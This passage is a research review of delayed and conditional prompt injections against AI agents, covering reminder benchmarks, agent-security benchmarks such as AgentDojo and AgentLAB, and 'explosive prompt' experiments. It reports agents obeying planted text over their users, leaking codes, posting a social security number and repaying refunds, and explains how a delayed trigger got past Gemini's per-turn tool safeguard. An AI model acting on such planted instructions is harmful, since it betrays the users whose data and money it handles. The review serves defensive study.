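*TriggerBench*, the source of the cello example, measures whether a model remembers information separately from whether it uses it. Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand, had a language model produce more, and kept 488 after filtering. In each, the user makes a remark early on, talks about other things for a while, and then says something that makes the remark matter. The scenarios cover misplaced belongings and similar states, appointments, personal rules, interrupted tasks, and temporary shortcuts in code that someone should undo. Variants bring the total to 1,265 tasks. The benchmark also includes matching recall questions about the same conversations for 440 scenarios.

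The basic conversations average about 2,500 tokens. To lengthen them to up to 100,000 tokens, the researchers inserted unrelated dialogues before the trigger, excluding any that mentioned the key facts. GPT-4o's recall stayed near-perfect at every length, but its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest version, which had only the remark and the trigger, to under 40% in the longest. The rate for an open Qwen3 reasoning model fell from 96% to 44%.

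The recall question helps the model considerably because it mentions the cello, which the trigger, "I've arrived", does not. Results across categories suggest how much this overlap matters. An order for a takeaway, for example, repeats the subject of a user's rule never to spend more than 50 dollars on one, and models still gave about 90% of the reminders for such personal rules at 100,000 tokens. Performance dropped much further in the categories for states, appointments and interrupted tasks, where more than 94% of the remarks shared no content words with their triggers. A planted instruction that names the word "thanks" should therefore be among the easier ones to carry out, while one that applies when the user "seems to be finishing up" should be harder.

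A model may also stay silent because it doesn't know that the user wants a reminder. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding an explicit request, such as asking for a heads-up, to the original remark. This is the part of *TriggerBench* closest to an ordinary deferred instruction. The figures below are for GPT-4.1 on scenarios about belongings and similar states:

| | Remark only | With a request for a reminder |
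|---|---|---|
| Basic conversation | 57.4% | 100.0% |
| Basic conversation, trigger arrives with another request | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| 40,000 tokens | 31.5% | 80.6% |
| 40,000 tokens, trigger arrives with another request | 13.0% | 40.7% |

GPT-4.1 gave every reminder when the request was explicit and the conversation was short. It missed most reminders when the conversation was long and the user asked for something else in the same message. Users often mention several things at once, so the last row may be the most realistic.

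The explicit request also caused more commission errors, in which the model gives a reminder after the need for it has passed. In these cases, GPT-4.1 correctly stayed silent in 82.4% of basic conversations without the request and 73.2% with it. GPT-5.2 stayed silent in only 44% of such cases. Its stronger tendency to remind does not seem to come from its reasoning, since with reasoning switched off it stayed silent in 43% and gave 90% of the reminders that were due. GPT-4o correctly stayed silent in 83% of cases but gave only 63% of due reminders. Because the only action in the test is a reminder, it cannot measure how often a model would make a more serious error, such as sending a payment that had been cancelled.

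Models are also less likely to carry out a deferred instruction when they do hard work between the instruction and its trigger. Zhang and colleagues gave the Qwen3 reasoning model a competition maths problem to solve before the trigger and left its full reasoning in the context. The model gave about 76% of reminders after problems that took some 3,000 tokens and about 40% after those that took 50,000. Among runs of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47% after solving the problem and 38% after getting it wrong. The researchers take this as a sign of how much spare capacity the model has, though hard problems may differ from easy ones in other ways. Either way, the effect of a delay depends on more than its length in tokens.

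### Instructions that apply all the time

Many more studies test standing instructions, such as "answer in capital letters", than instructions that wait for a cue. A standing instruction is easier to follow at any single turn, because the model doesn't have to notice a cue and each reply that follows the instruction becomes an example in the context for the next one. An instruction that waits for a cue, such as a request about Ana's report, may not come up for thirty turns and then give the model one chance to act. A standing instruction gives the model more chances to slip, so compliance has to be scored per turn. If a model complies on 98% of turns and its mistakes are independent, it gets through 50 turns without a mistake in only 36% of conversations.

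*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compared both kinds of rules within a single response. It ran over 8,000 prompts on three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt contained a writing task with a formatting rule, and most added another task, such as trivia, arithmetic or a summary. The models followed 86 to 89% of the rules when there was no added task, and adding one lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the task (the abstract gives the range as 2 to 21%).

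Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a response. Adding one maths problem to the prompt reduced compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on certain words did not fall, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. According to Mittal, this is because a model can apply a ban at every token, whereas it has to produce a closing phrase long after the instruction. Another possible explanation is that a model may have ended its essay with the required phrase and then solved the maths problem, which would fail the check even though the model had arguably remembered the rule. Each type of rule was tested with only six prompts, so the figures for individual types are rough.

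Stating the rule separately and repeating a reminder at the end brought compliance to between 90 and 100%. These prompts also left out the original writing task, which may explain part of the effect.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested whether models keep following standing instructions over much longer conversations, using 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The instructions came from real chats, and another language model checked every reply. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy across 11 models fell by an average of 26% with one instruction, 38% with three given together and 63% with three added over time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with one instruction and 40% when instructions accumulated. Accuracy recovered whenever a new instruction replaced the old one, then fell again.

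When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the constraint. This may explain some of the decline, but not all of it, because accuracy also fell by 27% in a setting where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

In Jia, Shen and colleagues' *One Battle After Another* (2025), a conversation continues until the model has failed several turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted about 19 turns on average and met every instruction on about 14 of them. However, Xu, Chen and colleagues' *COMPLEXIF* (2026) found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The number of constraints did matter, and most models' pass rate with three constraints was about a third of their pass rate with one.

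Ten turns may be too few to show the decline that *SEQUOR* found. Also, a strong model wrote the earlier replies in *COMPLEXIF* in advance, whereas *SEQUOR* keeps each model's own replies in the context, so a mistake at turn 12 remains as an example at turn 13.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) shows that when earlier assistant turns break a user's instruction, the model can go on to break it too. The user's first message asks for a certain behaviour throughout the conversation, such as translating each question into Russian. Up to 50 scripted assistant turns then do something else, such as translating into French, and the model answers the next question itself. When the instruction called for one fixed phrase, average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with an average of 27% over all 13 models. When it called for a full response, the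 overall average was 43%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's compliance on full responses from 57% to 92%.

The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed phrases 87% of the time when they agreed with its training (such as "I love being helpful") and 6% of the time when they were the opposite. Forgetting may not explain any of this, since the user in these conversations never objects to the French, and a model could reasonably conclude that French is fine.

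While a conditional instruction is dormant, the context also accumulates turns in which the agent did not act. These turns are consistent with the instruction, since the agent was right to wait, so they should affect its later behavior less than an open contradiction of the instruction would. None of these studies tests whether they have any effect.

### What a failure to act can mean

Even in people, failing to carry out a plan is weak evidence of forgetting it. In *Why do we forget?* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026), 102 students recorded 1,823 plans for the next day and gave a reason for each one they didn't carry out. Forgetting accounted for only about 10 to 14% of the failures. The other reasons they could choose from included changed priorities, lack of time, tiredness and outside causes such as bad weather.

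When an agent does not forward the mail after "thanks", there are three main explanations. It may have refused a stranger's request. It may have lost the instruction, for instance because compaction removed it. Or it may have missed the cue even though the instruction was still available, as GPT-4o did with most of the reminders in the longest conversations.

The recall question can reveal whether an agent has forgotten the instruction. To distinguish a missed cue from a refusal, an experimenter could copy the conversation and have the user's message also say that the condition has been met. If the agent then acts, it probably missed the cue the first time, and if it still does nothing, it probably refused. This check is a proposal, and pointing out the condition might make the agent suspicious.

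The simplest comparison is to have the user make the same harmless request. Suppose an agent carries it out in 50% of runs when the user makes it and in 10% when it comes from a stranger's email. If the agent remembers both requests equally well and notices the cue equally often, it accepts about one in five of the stranger's requests that it could have acted on. A later model that is just as willing to obey strangers, but carries out 95% of users' deferred requests, would carry out 19% of the stranger's, nearly doubling the attack success rate.

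## What existing agent injection benchmarks measure

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups InjecAgent, AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and WASP together because all four score a completed run by its outcome. This works for an imperative injection, whose effect should appear before the run ends. But if an injection tells the model to act when the user says "thanks", and the run ends before the user says it, the benchmark counts the attack as failed.

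### Inside AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a *state*, which is a store of made-up data such as an inbox, and tools that read or change it. A *user task* is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill from a file. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. For the workspace, Slack, travel and banking settings in turn, the first version had

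$$40\times6+21\times5+20\times7+16\times9=629$$

test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900.

The benchmark puts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a web page. It also stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, and the software uses this sequence to put the attack text in results the agent will probably read. This reduces the risk of a mistake like Leong's, where agents never encountered the attack because the document store was empty.

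When the agent has finished, one program checks whether it solved the user's task and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal, mainly by looking at how the state has changed. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three figures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack.
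- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The *targeted attack success rate* is the share in which it meets the attacker's goal.

The benchmark also gives agents the injection tasks as ordinary user requests, which shows whether they are able to do them.

In the main attack of the original AgentDojo study, the attacker posed as the user and told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's own. This attack succeeded in 57.7% of cases on GPT-4o, while three simpler wordings of the same goals each succeeded in less than 6%. AgentDojo scores therefore depend heavily on how the attacker phrases the request. All four wordings asked the agent to act immediately.

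### One run with two different instructions

Combining two tasks from the AgentDojo paper shows what the scoring misses. The user asks how many appointments she has on 15 May and wants a summary. The attacker wants the agent to email a security code from her inbox to an outside address. Suppose the attack text is in the description of one of that day's events.

With the usual wording, the agent calls the calendar tool and receives the attack text along with the events. It searches the inbox for the code, emails it to the attacker and then tells the user about her appointments. The security check finds the email, so the case counts as a successful attack.

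Suppose the attack text instead asks the agent to send the same email when the user next says "thanks". The agent calls the calendar tool, reads the text and answers the question correctly, and then the run ends. Because the agent sent no email, the benchmark counts the attack as failed, and the correct answer raises the agent's utility under attack. An agent that dismissed the instruction as spam would get the same scores as one that would have sent the code once the user said "thanks".

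In the four-cell design, this run is in the cell with the instruction but no trigger. An agent that follows the condition exactly should have an action rate near zero there (*P*₁₀). AgentDojo has no run in which the user replies, so it can't measure *P*₁₁, the action rate after the trigger.

The agent could still meet some conditions through its own work during a run, such as by opening a certain file, since some tasks take up to 18 tool calls. The final check would then count the conditional action, but would not show whether the agent had waited for the condition.

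Debenedetti and colleagues recognised this gap when they tested a defence called a tool filter. Before the model reads any outside data, it chooses the tools it needs for the user's task and loses access to the rest. An agent asked about appointments would keep the calendar tool but not the email tool, so it could not send the code. The filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. The researchers warn that it might fail if a user gives the agent several tasks in the same context, because an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a task that needs the same tools as the attack. AgentDojo did not include such conversations, so the 7.5% figure does not measure how well the filter resists delayed attacks. Its environments can still be used to test conditional attacks, as Szczepaniak and colleagues did with their explosive prompts.

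### InjecAgent, BIPIA, Agent Security Bench and WASP

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses an even shorter test. Each of its 1,054 cases assumes that the agent has already called the right tool for the user's request, and gives it a tool response containing the attacker's instruction. If the instruction asks for direct harm, such as unlocking the front door, the benchmark scores only the agent's next action. If it asks for private data, the benchmark also scores the action after that, because the agent has to fetch the data and then send it. An agent that only answers the user counts as having resisted the attack, but an agent with a dormant conditional goal would also only answer the user.

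*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that tests single responses rather than agents. Each prompt combines a user's request with a document containing an instruction, and the model writes one response. An attack succeeds if the response itself does what the attacker wanted, for example by recommending fake antivirus software. Yi and colleagues found that instructions worked best at the end of the document, and Debenedetti and colleagues found the same for tool results. A dormant instruction probably loses some of this advantage, because several turns of other text separate it from its trigger.

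*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack with a condition. The attacker adds worked examples to the system prompt in which a certain phrase in the user's request leads to an extra step using the attacker's tool. When the phrase appears in a real request, the agent may copy the extra step. The researchers call this a backdoor, although it requires no training and the condition is entirely in the context. GPT-4o used the attacker's tool in all such cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 8%, and the average over 13 models was 42%.

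This attack has no dormancy, because the phrase arrives with the request the agent is about to handle. It also requires control of both the system prompt and the user's message, which a stranger writing an email does not have. The researchers tested the agents without the phrase too, but only measured how often they completed the user's task. *P*₁₀ requires measuring how often they used the attacker's tool anyway.

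In another Agent Security Bench attack, the agent retrieves doctored plans, stored before the run in a database of past tasks, and may copy them. The attack worked in 7.9% of cases on average, the lowest rate of any attack type in the benchmark. The plans are examples to imitate and contain no instruction to wait for anything.

WASP tests web agents on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, with the attack text in issues and posts that ordinary users can write. It separately measures whether the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's and whether it achieves the attacker's goal. In tests from 2025, the attacks diverted agents in 17 to 86% of cases, but the agents achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%, partly because they were not capable enough to complete the task.

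The software around the model determined how much history WASP's agents kept. One setup showed the model only the current page, while others kept the last three observations or the last ten screenshots. A dormant instruction could therefore disappear from the context after a few clicks, even if the model would have followed it.

| Benchmark | User turns | Condition? | Delay before a trigger? | What carries over | What counts as success |
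|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | One | Not in the standard attacks | No | Context and state, until the task ends | The attacker's goal is met |
| InjecAgent | One | No | No | Only the result of a first data theft step | The next one or two actions do what the attacker asked |
| BIPIA | One | No | No | Nothing | The response does what the attacker asked |
| Agent Security Bench | One task | Only in the backdoor attack | No | Doctored plans, in the memory attack | The agent uses the attacker's tools |
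| WASP | One | No | No | From the current page only to ten screenshots | The agent is diverted, or the attacker's goal is met |

### Attacks spread over many steps

Some newer benchmarks use attacks that run over more turns. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 644 test cases in 28 settings, with a limit of 5 to 20 turns per attack, depending on its type. The attacker is the user in two of the five types, and plants text in material the agent reads in the other three. One language model plans each attack, another writes the text and revises it based on the agent's responses, and a third judges whether the attack has worked.

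The type closest to AgentDojo is *task injection*. To get the agent to send an email while it is adding a calendar event, the attacker first gives it a reason to search the inbox, which makes the email look like part of the job. Jiang and colleagues compared this with AgentDojo's single message:

| Model | Single message | Attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
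| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The longer attack succeeded more often on three of these models, but it also used a planner and an adaptive attacker, so the gain is not due to length alone. Success rates rose with the maximum number of turns that Jiang and colleagues allowed.

AgentLAB's *memory poisoning* is closer to a dormant instruction. The agent reads emails, code or product pages containing false statements about the user's preferences, and saves these statements to memory. Later, the user makes a request that calls for caution. In one example, the user asks the agent to post each line of a file on social media. The saved notes suggest that the user routinely automates such uploads, and the agent posts a line containing a social security number.

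These attacks succeeded in 35 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. They involve a delay and stored text, but the notes do not specify a trigger or a particular action to take when it occurs. There is no clean twin to compare these rates with, so they may include cases in which the agent would have posted the number anyway. Liu and colleagues list other benchmarks that poison an agent's memory for later retrieval.

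Liu and colleagues studied *staged* injections against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The attacker tailors the text to the task in advance and cannot change it during the run. At least two connected steps have to advance the attacker's goal while the agent continues its normal work. In one case, an agent handling refunds reads a false claim that an earlier refund never reached the customer. It checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then pays the $3,612.59 refund again, three significant steps after reading the claim.

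The study contains 479 successful attacks, each matched with a run without the injection. It includes only attacks that worked, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. It also labels 3,112 individual messages and tool calls by whether each should be blocked. A test with labels for individual actions could show whether an agent acted before or after a trigger, which AgentDojo's final check cannot show.

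### Spreading an attack out or planting it once

In most of AgentLAB's attacks, the attacker keeps supplying new text, which can steer the agent at each step. In the email example, the attacker writes only once. The instruction has to remain available while the agent does other work, and the agent has to connect it with "thanks" without further prompting. If an experimenter removed all attacker text after the first message, a task injection that depended on later messages should fail, but the email could still work.

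Adding turns may therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. It gives AgentLAB's attacker more opportunities to persuade the agent. But it also puts more distance between an instruction planted once and its trigger, which can weaken the instruction's effect, as Li and colleagues found with false facts. A single score for "long-horizon attacks" that combined both kinds could hide these opposite effects.

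The refund case is harder to classify because a single false claim was enough to get the agent to pay. The claim gave the agent a reason to make the payment as part of its current work, and it did so after checking the details. The agent was not waiting for a later event, so an experimenter could not withhold a trigger to test whether the payment depended on it.

### Developers' own tests

AI companies also report injection tests in *system cards*, which they publish about new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection among its tests of agents. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as Anthropic's most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

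Readers cannot tell from a claim that one model is more robust than its predecessors whether the test included a condition or a delay. They need to know whether the run continued after the agent's first answer and whether a later message met a condition in the planted text. The same applies to scores from OpenAI and Google.

### What a low score says about dormant instructions

An agent with a low attack success rate on AgentDojo or a similar benchmark rarely obeys injected instructions when it reads them, at least in the wordings tested. Whether it would also resist a dormant instruction, such as an email telling it to act once the user says "thanks", may depend on when it decides. If the agent rejects the request while reading the email and does not reconsider, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. If it decides only after the user says "thanks", when the original task is finished and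 the suspicious email is several turns back, it might accept a request that it would have refused earlier.

Szczepaniak and colleagues provide the best evidence that the two rates can differ. The models they tested carried out conditional requests far more often than imperative ones. This does not prove that the models decided late, since a conditional request may look less suspicious on first reading. In AgentLAB, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection, but 38.8% of the memory attacks succeeded. This is weaker evidence because memory attacks differ from task injections in much more than timing.

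A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. In the original AgentDojo tests, Command R+ met the attacker's goal in 1% of cases, but it solved only 25% of user tasks even without an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 78% of user tasks and met the attacker's goal in 34% of cases. A high score doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable to dormant instructions, because the agent may obey an order immediately but overlook the same order twenty turns later, as GPT-4o often did with users' reminders in *TriggerBench*.

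AgentDojo would need only a few changes to measure dormant instructions directly. The test could keep the context and state after the agent's first answer, add the user's next message according to the four-cell design, and run the existing security check after every turn. AgentSentry, which presents a defence against injections, already includes a suite of tests with delayed triggers.

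## Conditional injections that fire later in the same conversation

Delayed injections worked on commercial assistants years before researchers measured how often such attacks succeed. The early demonstrations show how these attacks get past safeguards. A 2026 study by Szczepaniak and colleagues compares conditional and imperative wordings of the same requests.

### Early demonstrations on Gemini and Copilot

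In November 2023, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, was testing Google's assistant Bard, now called Gemini. When a turn brought in untrusted material, such as a stranger's email, a safeguard stopped the assistant from using the tool that opens the user's own mail and documents. The safeguard lasted only for that turn. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes an email that got round it by asking for a document search at the user's next request. When that request came, Gemini searched the user's files and printed a document into the chat. The harm was limited because Google had already closed a known route for sending such text to an attacker.

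By March 2024 Rehberger had also tried a condition without a delay. In Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?*, a single email contains different instructions for three recipients. Microsoft's Copilot had access to the user's name and followed the matching instruction each time. One recipient asked about the email and learned only that the message was not for them.

A third demonstration, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (February 2025), planted false information that lasted beyond the conversation. The user asks Gemini to summarise a document. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save invented facts about the user if the user replies with one of a few common words. Gemini then adds a question that invites such a reply. When Rehberger replied "yes", Gemini stored the facts in its long-term memory.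 Google rated the problem as unlikely and low-impact. Nassi and colleagues used the same kind of delay in the calendar invitations they sent later that year.

### The matched-pair experiment

These posts show that the attacks can work, but they don't report success rates or compare the attacks with unconditional instructions. Szczepaniak and colleagues built 896 matched pairs of injections to do both. The two versions in a pair share a malicious goal, a document containing the planted text, and a simulated environment taken from AgentDojo. One version orders the action outright, while the other, which the researchers call an *explosive prompt*, asks for it once the user has said or requested something.

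Each run has two turns. In the first, the agent reads the planted text while doing a harmless task, such as summarising email. In the second, the user sends the message that meets the condition. Runs with the imperative version get the same second message, so both versions have two chances to work.

A run counts as a success if the agent calls a tool that the researchers matched to the goal in advance, and the call has valid arguments and executes. If the goal is to steal data, for example, sending an email or sharing a file counts. The matching is based on the tool and not the recipient, so an innocent email could in principle count as an attack.

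| Model | Imperative, either turn | Conditional, either turn | Conditional, turn 1 | Conditional, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 (reasoning off) | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
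| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% | | |

The conditional injection succeeded more often on every model, and each difference was highly significant under McNemar's test. The agents also mostly waited for the trigger. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which seems to be poor both at ignoring injected instructions and at waiting. It often acted as soon as it read the text, and in only 8.4% of its conditional runs did it hold off in the first turn and then produce the action in the second.

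The imperative version never worked in the second turn on any of the seven models. This rules out the extra turn as the reason for the gap. It also makes innocent emails less of a concern, because if the second message often led agents to use these tools for ordinary reasons, it should have happened in some of the imperative runs. With no cases in 896 runs, the upper end of the Wilson interval is about 0.4% for each model.

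Those imperative runs are a fair stand-in for the cell of the four-cell design with a trigger and no conditional instruction. The study has no runs that pair a conditional instruction with a neutral message, because the second message always meets the condition. An agent that waits for "thanks" therefore gets the same score as one that acts at the next turn whatever the user says. The results show that the agents delayed the action, but they don't fully establish that the agents were tracking the condition.

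The mean of 16.5% describes none of the models well. Four of them obeyed no imperative injections, yet they obeyed 34.2%, 13.1%, 2.1% and 2.1% of the conditional versions. Resisting every imperative injection therefore did not predict how a model would handle conditional ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues emphasise that the two most susceptible models, Grok-4.20 and Llama-3.1-70B, almost never obeyed imperative injections, but the Qwen models refused these just as reliably and resisted most of the conditional ones too.

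### Which triggers and goals worked

Conversational closings such as "thanks" and "bye" were by far the most effective triggers. Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the instructions whose trigger was a closing, 19.3% of those whose trigger was a task request, and 2.3% of those whose trigger was what the researchers call a "meta reference". For GPT-4.1 the figures were 24.6%, 5.3% and 1.5%. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of triggers, and would have been much higher if every trigger had been a closing.

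Szczepaniak and colleagues point out that users are inattentive when they sign off. That makes closings attractive to an attacker, but it can't explain why the agents responded to them, since no real user was watching. A likelier reason is that "thanks" leaves the agent with nothing else to do, while a request for a summary gives it a competing task. Similarly, *TriggerBench* found that GPT-4.1 missed users' own reminders far more often when the trigger arrived along with another request. A closing is also a short, fixed phrase that is easy to match to the condition.

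How often a model followed the planted instructions also depended on the goal, and the pattern differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B carried out 75% of the instructions to let an outsider into a Slack workspace and none of those to make unwanted travel bookings. GPT-4.1 carried out 15% of the Slack instructions and 41% of the travel ones. The Qwen models acted almost only on the Slack instructions, and often described the planted text as phishing. Grok-4.20 acted on all nine kinds of goal, at rates from 16% to 64%. The ranking of these models in a test with a single goal would therefore depend heavily on which goal was used.

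### A model trained to ignore injections

The most informative result comes from Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) describes a method that puts untrusted material in a separate "input" section of the prompt and trains on examples with a stray instruction planted there. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the input contains the word "omelette" along with a question about the origins of yoga. The model is rewarded for giving the recipe rather than answering the yoga question. On AgentDojo, this training cut the attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9%.

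Szczepaniak and colleagues ran this model and the original Llama on 2,002 further pairs:

| Model | Imperative | Conditional, turn 1 | Conditional, turn 2 | Conditional, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The training eliminated all the successful attacks in the first turn but only about a third of those in the second. All the attacks that still succeeded did so when the trigger arrived. The true success rate may be two or three percentage points higher than the reported 11.8%, because some requests exceeded the context limit and produced empty replies, which counted as resistance.

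The original Llama's results also qualify the main experiment by showing that how much a condition adds depends a good deal on the setup. The original Llama obeyed 18.7% of the imperative instructions, whereas its close relative Llama-3.1-70B obeyed only one of 896 in the main experiment. The conditional wording still did better, but by 9 points instead of 26. The two experiments used different sets of pairs and formatted untrusted text differently, so the model may not be the main reason for these differences.

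Each example Chen and colleagues show has one request and one piece of untrusted input, with no later user turn. Training on such examples can teach a model to rely on where an instruction appears. An earlier version of the method always put the injected instruction at the end of the input, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. Varying the position fixed this, but the training may not have covered conversations that continue after the untrusted text.

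Szczepaniak and colleagues tried to train Meta-SecAlign to resist these delayed injections. They added 1,200 training examples in which a conditional instruction arrives in the first turn, a harmless trigger follows in the second, and the preferred response is to do nothing. The attack success rate fell only to 9.6% at best, and rose to 10.4% by the end of training. The new examples left out the most common triggers, "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure", so the model had to generalise to them. A larger training run might do better. The researchers conclude that a defence should catch the instruction before the model reads it, and they built a detector, DeFuse, to do so.

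### Trials on nine commercial agents

The same study tested nine products in August 2026, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant. For the eight coding tools, the researchers planted the text in the introductory file of a software project. The user asked the agent to download and read the project, then sent a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack succeeded if test data the researchers had placed reached a server they controlled. The attacks on Google Assistant had other goals, such as operating home devices and deleting calendar events.

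Each product faced 30 conditional attacks and 30 imperative ones. The success rate of the conditional attacks ranged from 43% on Codex to 83% on Google's Gemini CLI. The imperative attacks succeeded once on Gemini CLI and never on the other products.

With 30 trials, the 95% interval is 27% to 61% for a rate of 43%, about 66% to 93% for 83%, and 0% to 11% for no successes. Even the weakest conditional result is therefore clearly above its imperative counterpart, but most of the products can't be ranked against each other. Several products were running small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the rates don't carry over to the same products with stronger models.

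The imperative attacks may have been unusually easy to refuse. The researchers call them naive and acknowledge that a stronger version could narrow the gap. Wording can matter a lot here, as it did in the original AgentDojo tests.

These trials can't show whether the model or the software around it made the difference. A product may restrict its tools only while it is handling untrusted material, as Gemini did in 2023. An attack that waits one turn would then succeed even if the model were equally likely to follow the immediate and delayed versions. The main experiment avoided this problem because it had no such safeguards.

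### Why a condition might help

The gap in the main experiment has three main possible explanations. Models may have learned to refuse commands in retrieved text but may be unfamiliar with conditional sentences. The request may seem harmless when the model reads it, because it requires no action yet. Or the model may treat the planted text as a trusted part of the conversation by the time the trigger arrives.

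Unfamiliar wording can't be the full explanation, because all the trigger groups used conditional wording, yet Grok-4.20's success rate ranged from 2.3% to 59.6% across them. Extra training that made conditional instructions more familiar to Meta-SecAlign helped only a little, though the test was too small to be conclusive. Szczepaniak and colleagues have better evidence that unfamiliarity matters for separate text classifiers, which improved greatly after training on conditional examples.

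If the conditional request seems harmless at first, that would explain why the imperative version never worked in the second turn. A model that reads a plain order to forward someone's mail may warn the user, and that warning is still in the context when the user says "thanks". After a conditional request, the model may give no warning. But conditional requests don't always seem more harmless than imperative ones. PIGuard, a classifier for detecting injections, flagged 47% of the conditional texts and 24% of the imperative ones before any extra training. An experimenter could test the explanation by swapping the agents' first replies between the two conditions, so that the conditional runs contain a warning and the imperative runs don't.

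Szczepaniak and colleagues favour the third explanation for Meta-SecAlign. They argue that by the second turn the instruction is part of the trusted conversation history rather than the untrusted data. But the imperative instruction is in the same history, and no model acted on it then, so being in the history is not enough to make a model follow an instruction. The email's keys and values don't change after the model has read it, so any gain in trust must come from how later tokens attend to them.

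This can happen when the agent repeats the instruction in its own reply. Rehberger's document made Gemini do that, so when the user said yes, the condition was in text Gemini had written. To see how much this matters, an evaluator could compare the matched-pair runs in which the first reply repeated the instruction with those in which it did not.

Models do confuse sources in this way. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to estimate from a model's activations whether the model treats a passage as coming from the user, a tool or its own reasoning. When they relabelled real user messages as tool output, the probes for the four models they studied still gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command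 least like user text, and 70% when the probe rated it most like user text. The commands were all meant to be carried out immediately, so the results don't show whether the confusion grows from one turn to the next.

The matched pairs can't separate the effects of unfamiliar wording and apparent harmlessness, because every conditional instruction had both properties. Two more versions of each request would help. One would have a condition but no delay, because the condition would already be true when the agent reads it, as in Rehberger's Copilot email. The other would have a delay but no real condition, because it would tell the agent to act in its next reply, much like his first Gemini email. The wording probably matters if only the first version works, and the delay probably matters if only the second does.

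### Beyond one turn of delay

In all these experiments the trigger came one turn after the planted text. Szczepaniak and colleagues note that in longer sessions, summaries or a change of topic might keep the instruction from taking effect. The choice of models is another limit, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and the researchers ran both in compressed form. But newer models are not necessarily safer. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash carried out more than half of the delayed attacks under each of their three strategies.

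*SEAL* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when the trigger comes long after the instruction. Zhou, Li and colleagues wrote a conditional instruction into a tool's description, asking the agent to call that tool whenever it came across a corrupted passage. They placed one such passage at a chosen point in a 20-step task and ran each position 20 times. Most models' success rates fell close to zero as the task went on. Qwen2.5-72B followed the instruction in some early steps and then quickly stopped, and Qwen2.5-7B failed from the start.

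The smaller model could still use the instruction, however. When Zhou and colleagues began its reasoning with a few words that mentioned the corrupted text, its success rate rose to around 90% throughout the task. This resembles the *TriggerBench* results for users' reminders. The added words may also have prompted the model to use the tool, so the experiment is clearer evidence that the instruction was still usable than of why the model had failed to follow it.

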